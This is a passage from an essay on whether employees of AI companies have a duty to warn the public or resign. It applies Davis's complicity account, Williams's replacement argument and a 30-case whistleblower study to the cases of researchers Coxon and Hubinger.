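Michael Davis, a philosopher who works on professional ethics, argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that De George's approach doesn't fit the cases people most admire, because whistleblowers often prevent no harm. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, told investigators about its faulty seals after it exploded, too late to save the crew.

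Davis bases the duty on complicity, meaning a person's own part in a wrong. In his view, people must reveal what they know when all of this is true:

- They learned it through their work for an organisation they belong to voluntarily.
- They believe that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong.
- They believe that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak out.
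- Both beliefs are justified and true.

They need not show that speaking out will prevent any harm.

It matters less here that the harm is only forecast. Drunk drivers who get home safely have still wronged the people they put at risk. Similarly, a company that exposes everyone to a large risk without their agreement or a plan to control it may be doing wrong now, even if the disaster never comes. But Davis requires the employee's belief that the company is doing wrong to be true, and Coxon and Anthropic's leaders disagree about whether it is. Building the technology might be the lesser evil if a careful company would only hand the lead to a careless one by stopping. Davis's account can't settle whether the company is doing wrong, but it does show that an employee has to decide this.

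If the company is in the wrong, the duty falls most heavily on the executives who set the pace and on pretraining researchers like Coxon, whose work makes the models more capable. It also applies to an engineer who speeds up training runs. An alignment researcher's duty is harder to judge, because the work makes models safer but can also help the company justify training the next one. A payroll clerk contributes so indirectly that the duty barely applies, and has little to reveal anyway. An outside evaluator isn't a member of the organisation, so any duty to warn people must come from somewhere else.

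Davis requires people to reveal what they know, but doesn't require them to resign. Hubinger met that requirement while staying in his job, by telling the public that his employer had no plan. A pretraining researcher who quit after several years without saying anything would not have met it, because the models they helped build would still be running.

### Reasons to leave and reasons to stay

People who leave can at least stop contributing to something they think is wrong. Coxon asked other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind. Someone who doesn't want to has a strong reason not to take part, whatever others do.

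Leaving also makes a warning more believable. Coxon quit the industry two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and he told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. That makes it hard to believe he was talking about extinction to make AI products seem powerful, as sceptics have long suspected AI companies of doing. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI as well, and the regulation he wants could reduce that equity's value.

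Giving up money wasn't enough to make people listen, though. paddo argues that Coxon's posts spread so much further than earlier resignations because people still inside the companies confirmed them. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the Hugging Face break-in had already frightened the public. Coxon no longer had anything to promote, and Hubinger knew how the research was going that week, so each made the other more convincing.

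The argument for staying is that it gives staff influence. Hubinger works on the problem he thinks could kill everyone, and he probably can't do that work as well without access to the most capable models. Stanciuc reads Hubinger's reply as coming from someone who finds the reasons for staying good enough and is honest about the danger.

But influence is easy to overestimate. Turner's 25 pages didn't stop a contract, and OpenAI's Superalignment team couldn't get the computing power it needed. People who stay to change the company should be able to name something they have changed, or a decision in the next few months that they could affect. They could also write down in advance what would make them leave, such as the company training a model over its safety staff's objections. Otherwise they can keep putting off deciding whether to leave while their shares vest.

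### Would someone less careful take the job?

The philosopher Bernard Williams described the replacement argument in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, could get a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples, who will do the research with more enthusiasm. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the importance of George giving his working life to a project he rejects.

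AI companies make the same argument about themselves. Anthropic's staff, as Coxon describes them, believe they must build superintelligence because otherwise someone less responsible will. Leo Gao, who was working at OpenAI when he signed "Pacing the Frontier", described a "deadly race" that no actor is willing to leave on its own. But each company's presence in the race gives the others their reason to stay in it. Even if stopping alone would achieve little, the companies may still be wrong to do nothing towards stopping together.

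For an individual, the argument for staying holds only if the company will fill the job, the new person will be less careful, and the job leaves room for care to make a difference.

The first is usually true. Suppose a company has 50 pretraining researchers and needs three months to replace one who leaves. It loses three of the 600 months of work they would have done in a year, or half of 1 per cent. Coxon's resignation can't have slowed Anthropic down much, and nobody should resign in order to slow a company down.

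It is less certain that the replacement will be less careful, because plenty of worried people still apply to these companies. But if everyone who shares Coxon's fears leaves, the people who decide whether to start the next training run will be those who fear it least. This is the best argument for staying, though it is stronger for a large group than for one person.

The third assumption is false for many jobs. A cautious person who leads alignment research, or who can stop a launch, may do far more good than a careless successor, but one who makes pretraining 2 per cent more efficient produces much the same model as anyone else would. The replacement argument therefore supports Hubinger's decision to stay more strongly than it would have supported Coxon staying.

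Even where all three hold, the replacement argument can show at most that resigning would change little. If building the models is wrong, the person who builds them still does wrong. Volkswagen could have found someone else to write its cheating software, but James Liang still went to prison for helping to write it.

### What 30 whistleblowers did

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied how people in other industries came to report wrongdoing. They drew their cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, they typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on interviews, press reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields. They gave a range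 where evidence was missing.

At least 26 of the 30 seemed to have a moral motive, though rarely only a moral one. At least ten held a grudge, and eight had a financial motive. Half first reported inside the organisation and half outside it, but at least 83 per cent eventually reported outside. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and at least 77 per cent of the 30 spoke up while they still had the job.

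Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and the experience damaged the careers of 43 to 57 per cent. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on a report each discouraged at least 40 per cent of them.

The study has serious limits. It covers only thirty cases, famous whistleblowers may differ from unknown ones, and motives are hard to judge from published accounts because people have good reason to present themselves as selfless. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this last problem by comparing several accounts of each case. De George wants employees to judge how likely a warning is to work, but the study's figures can't help them do that because it included only people whose reports had succeeded.

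Coxon differs from most of the whistleblowers in the sample. He warned, as he was leaving, about something that hadn't happened, whereas at least 90 per cent of them knew the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing, and in 80 per cent of cases it was continuing.

This also limits what rewards can do. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a share of any fine, possibly more than the 10 to 30 per cent that American financial regulators pay. Menin has proposed a similar bill in New York. Coxon would have received nothing, because he didn't allege a specific violation. An engineer who reported that the company had skipped a required test might receive something, but the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, so at those rates the reward would be at most $300,000, less than a fifth of what Kokotajlo was prepared to lose.

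### Pay, rare knowledge and personal cost

High pay doesn't by itself oblige anyone to warn the public, since a badly paid researcher may know just as much. But it does weaken the excuse that a researcher can't afford to speak out, because someone with several years' salary in the bank can survive losing a job. It should also make people suspicious of their own reasoning, because a researcher whose shares rise with the company's valuation will tend to find the arguments for staying persuasive.

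A person has a stronger duty to speak when few others know what they know, as with an engineer who alone has noticed a skipped test. Coxon knew what insiders privately feared, but so did many other people, more than a thousand of whom had just signed a statement about it. Hubinger knows something much rarer, how far alignment research is from working, so his duty to be candid is stronger than Coxon's was.

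Whether personal loss can cancel the duty depends on the employee's own part in the danger. Nobody has to run into a burning building to save a stranger, but someone who is helping to feed the fire can't carry on just because stopping would mean losing their salary. Personal loss is therefore a good excuse on De George's account, which treats the employee mainly as a person who could prevent harm, and a weaker one on Davis's.

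Even for contributors, how they have to speak depends on what they would lose. Coxon gave up equity that he hadn't yet earned, but he still had his OpenAI equity. A researcher on a work visa, with children at school, might have to leave the country after resigning. It would be unreasonable to expect that person to resign in front of 100 million people, but some ways of warning the public require less sacrifice, such as signing "Pacing the Frontier". Before the hearing, Menin also invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially", according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). New York's general whistleblower law could protect staff in the state who accept. But unless the company has broken a law, they would have to show a substantial and specific danger, which is hard to do for a model that nobody has built yet.
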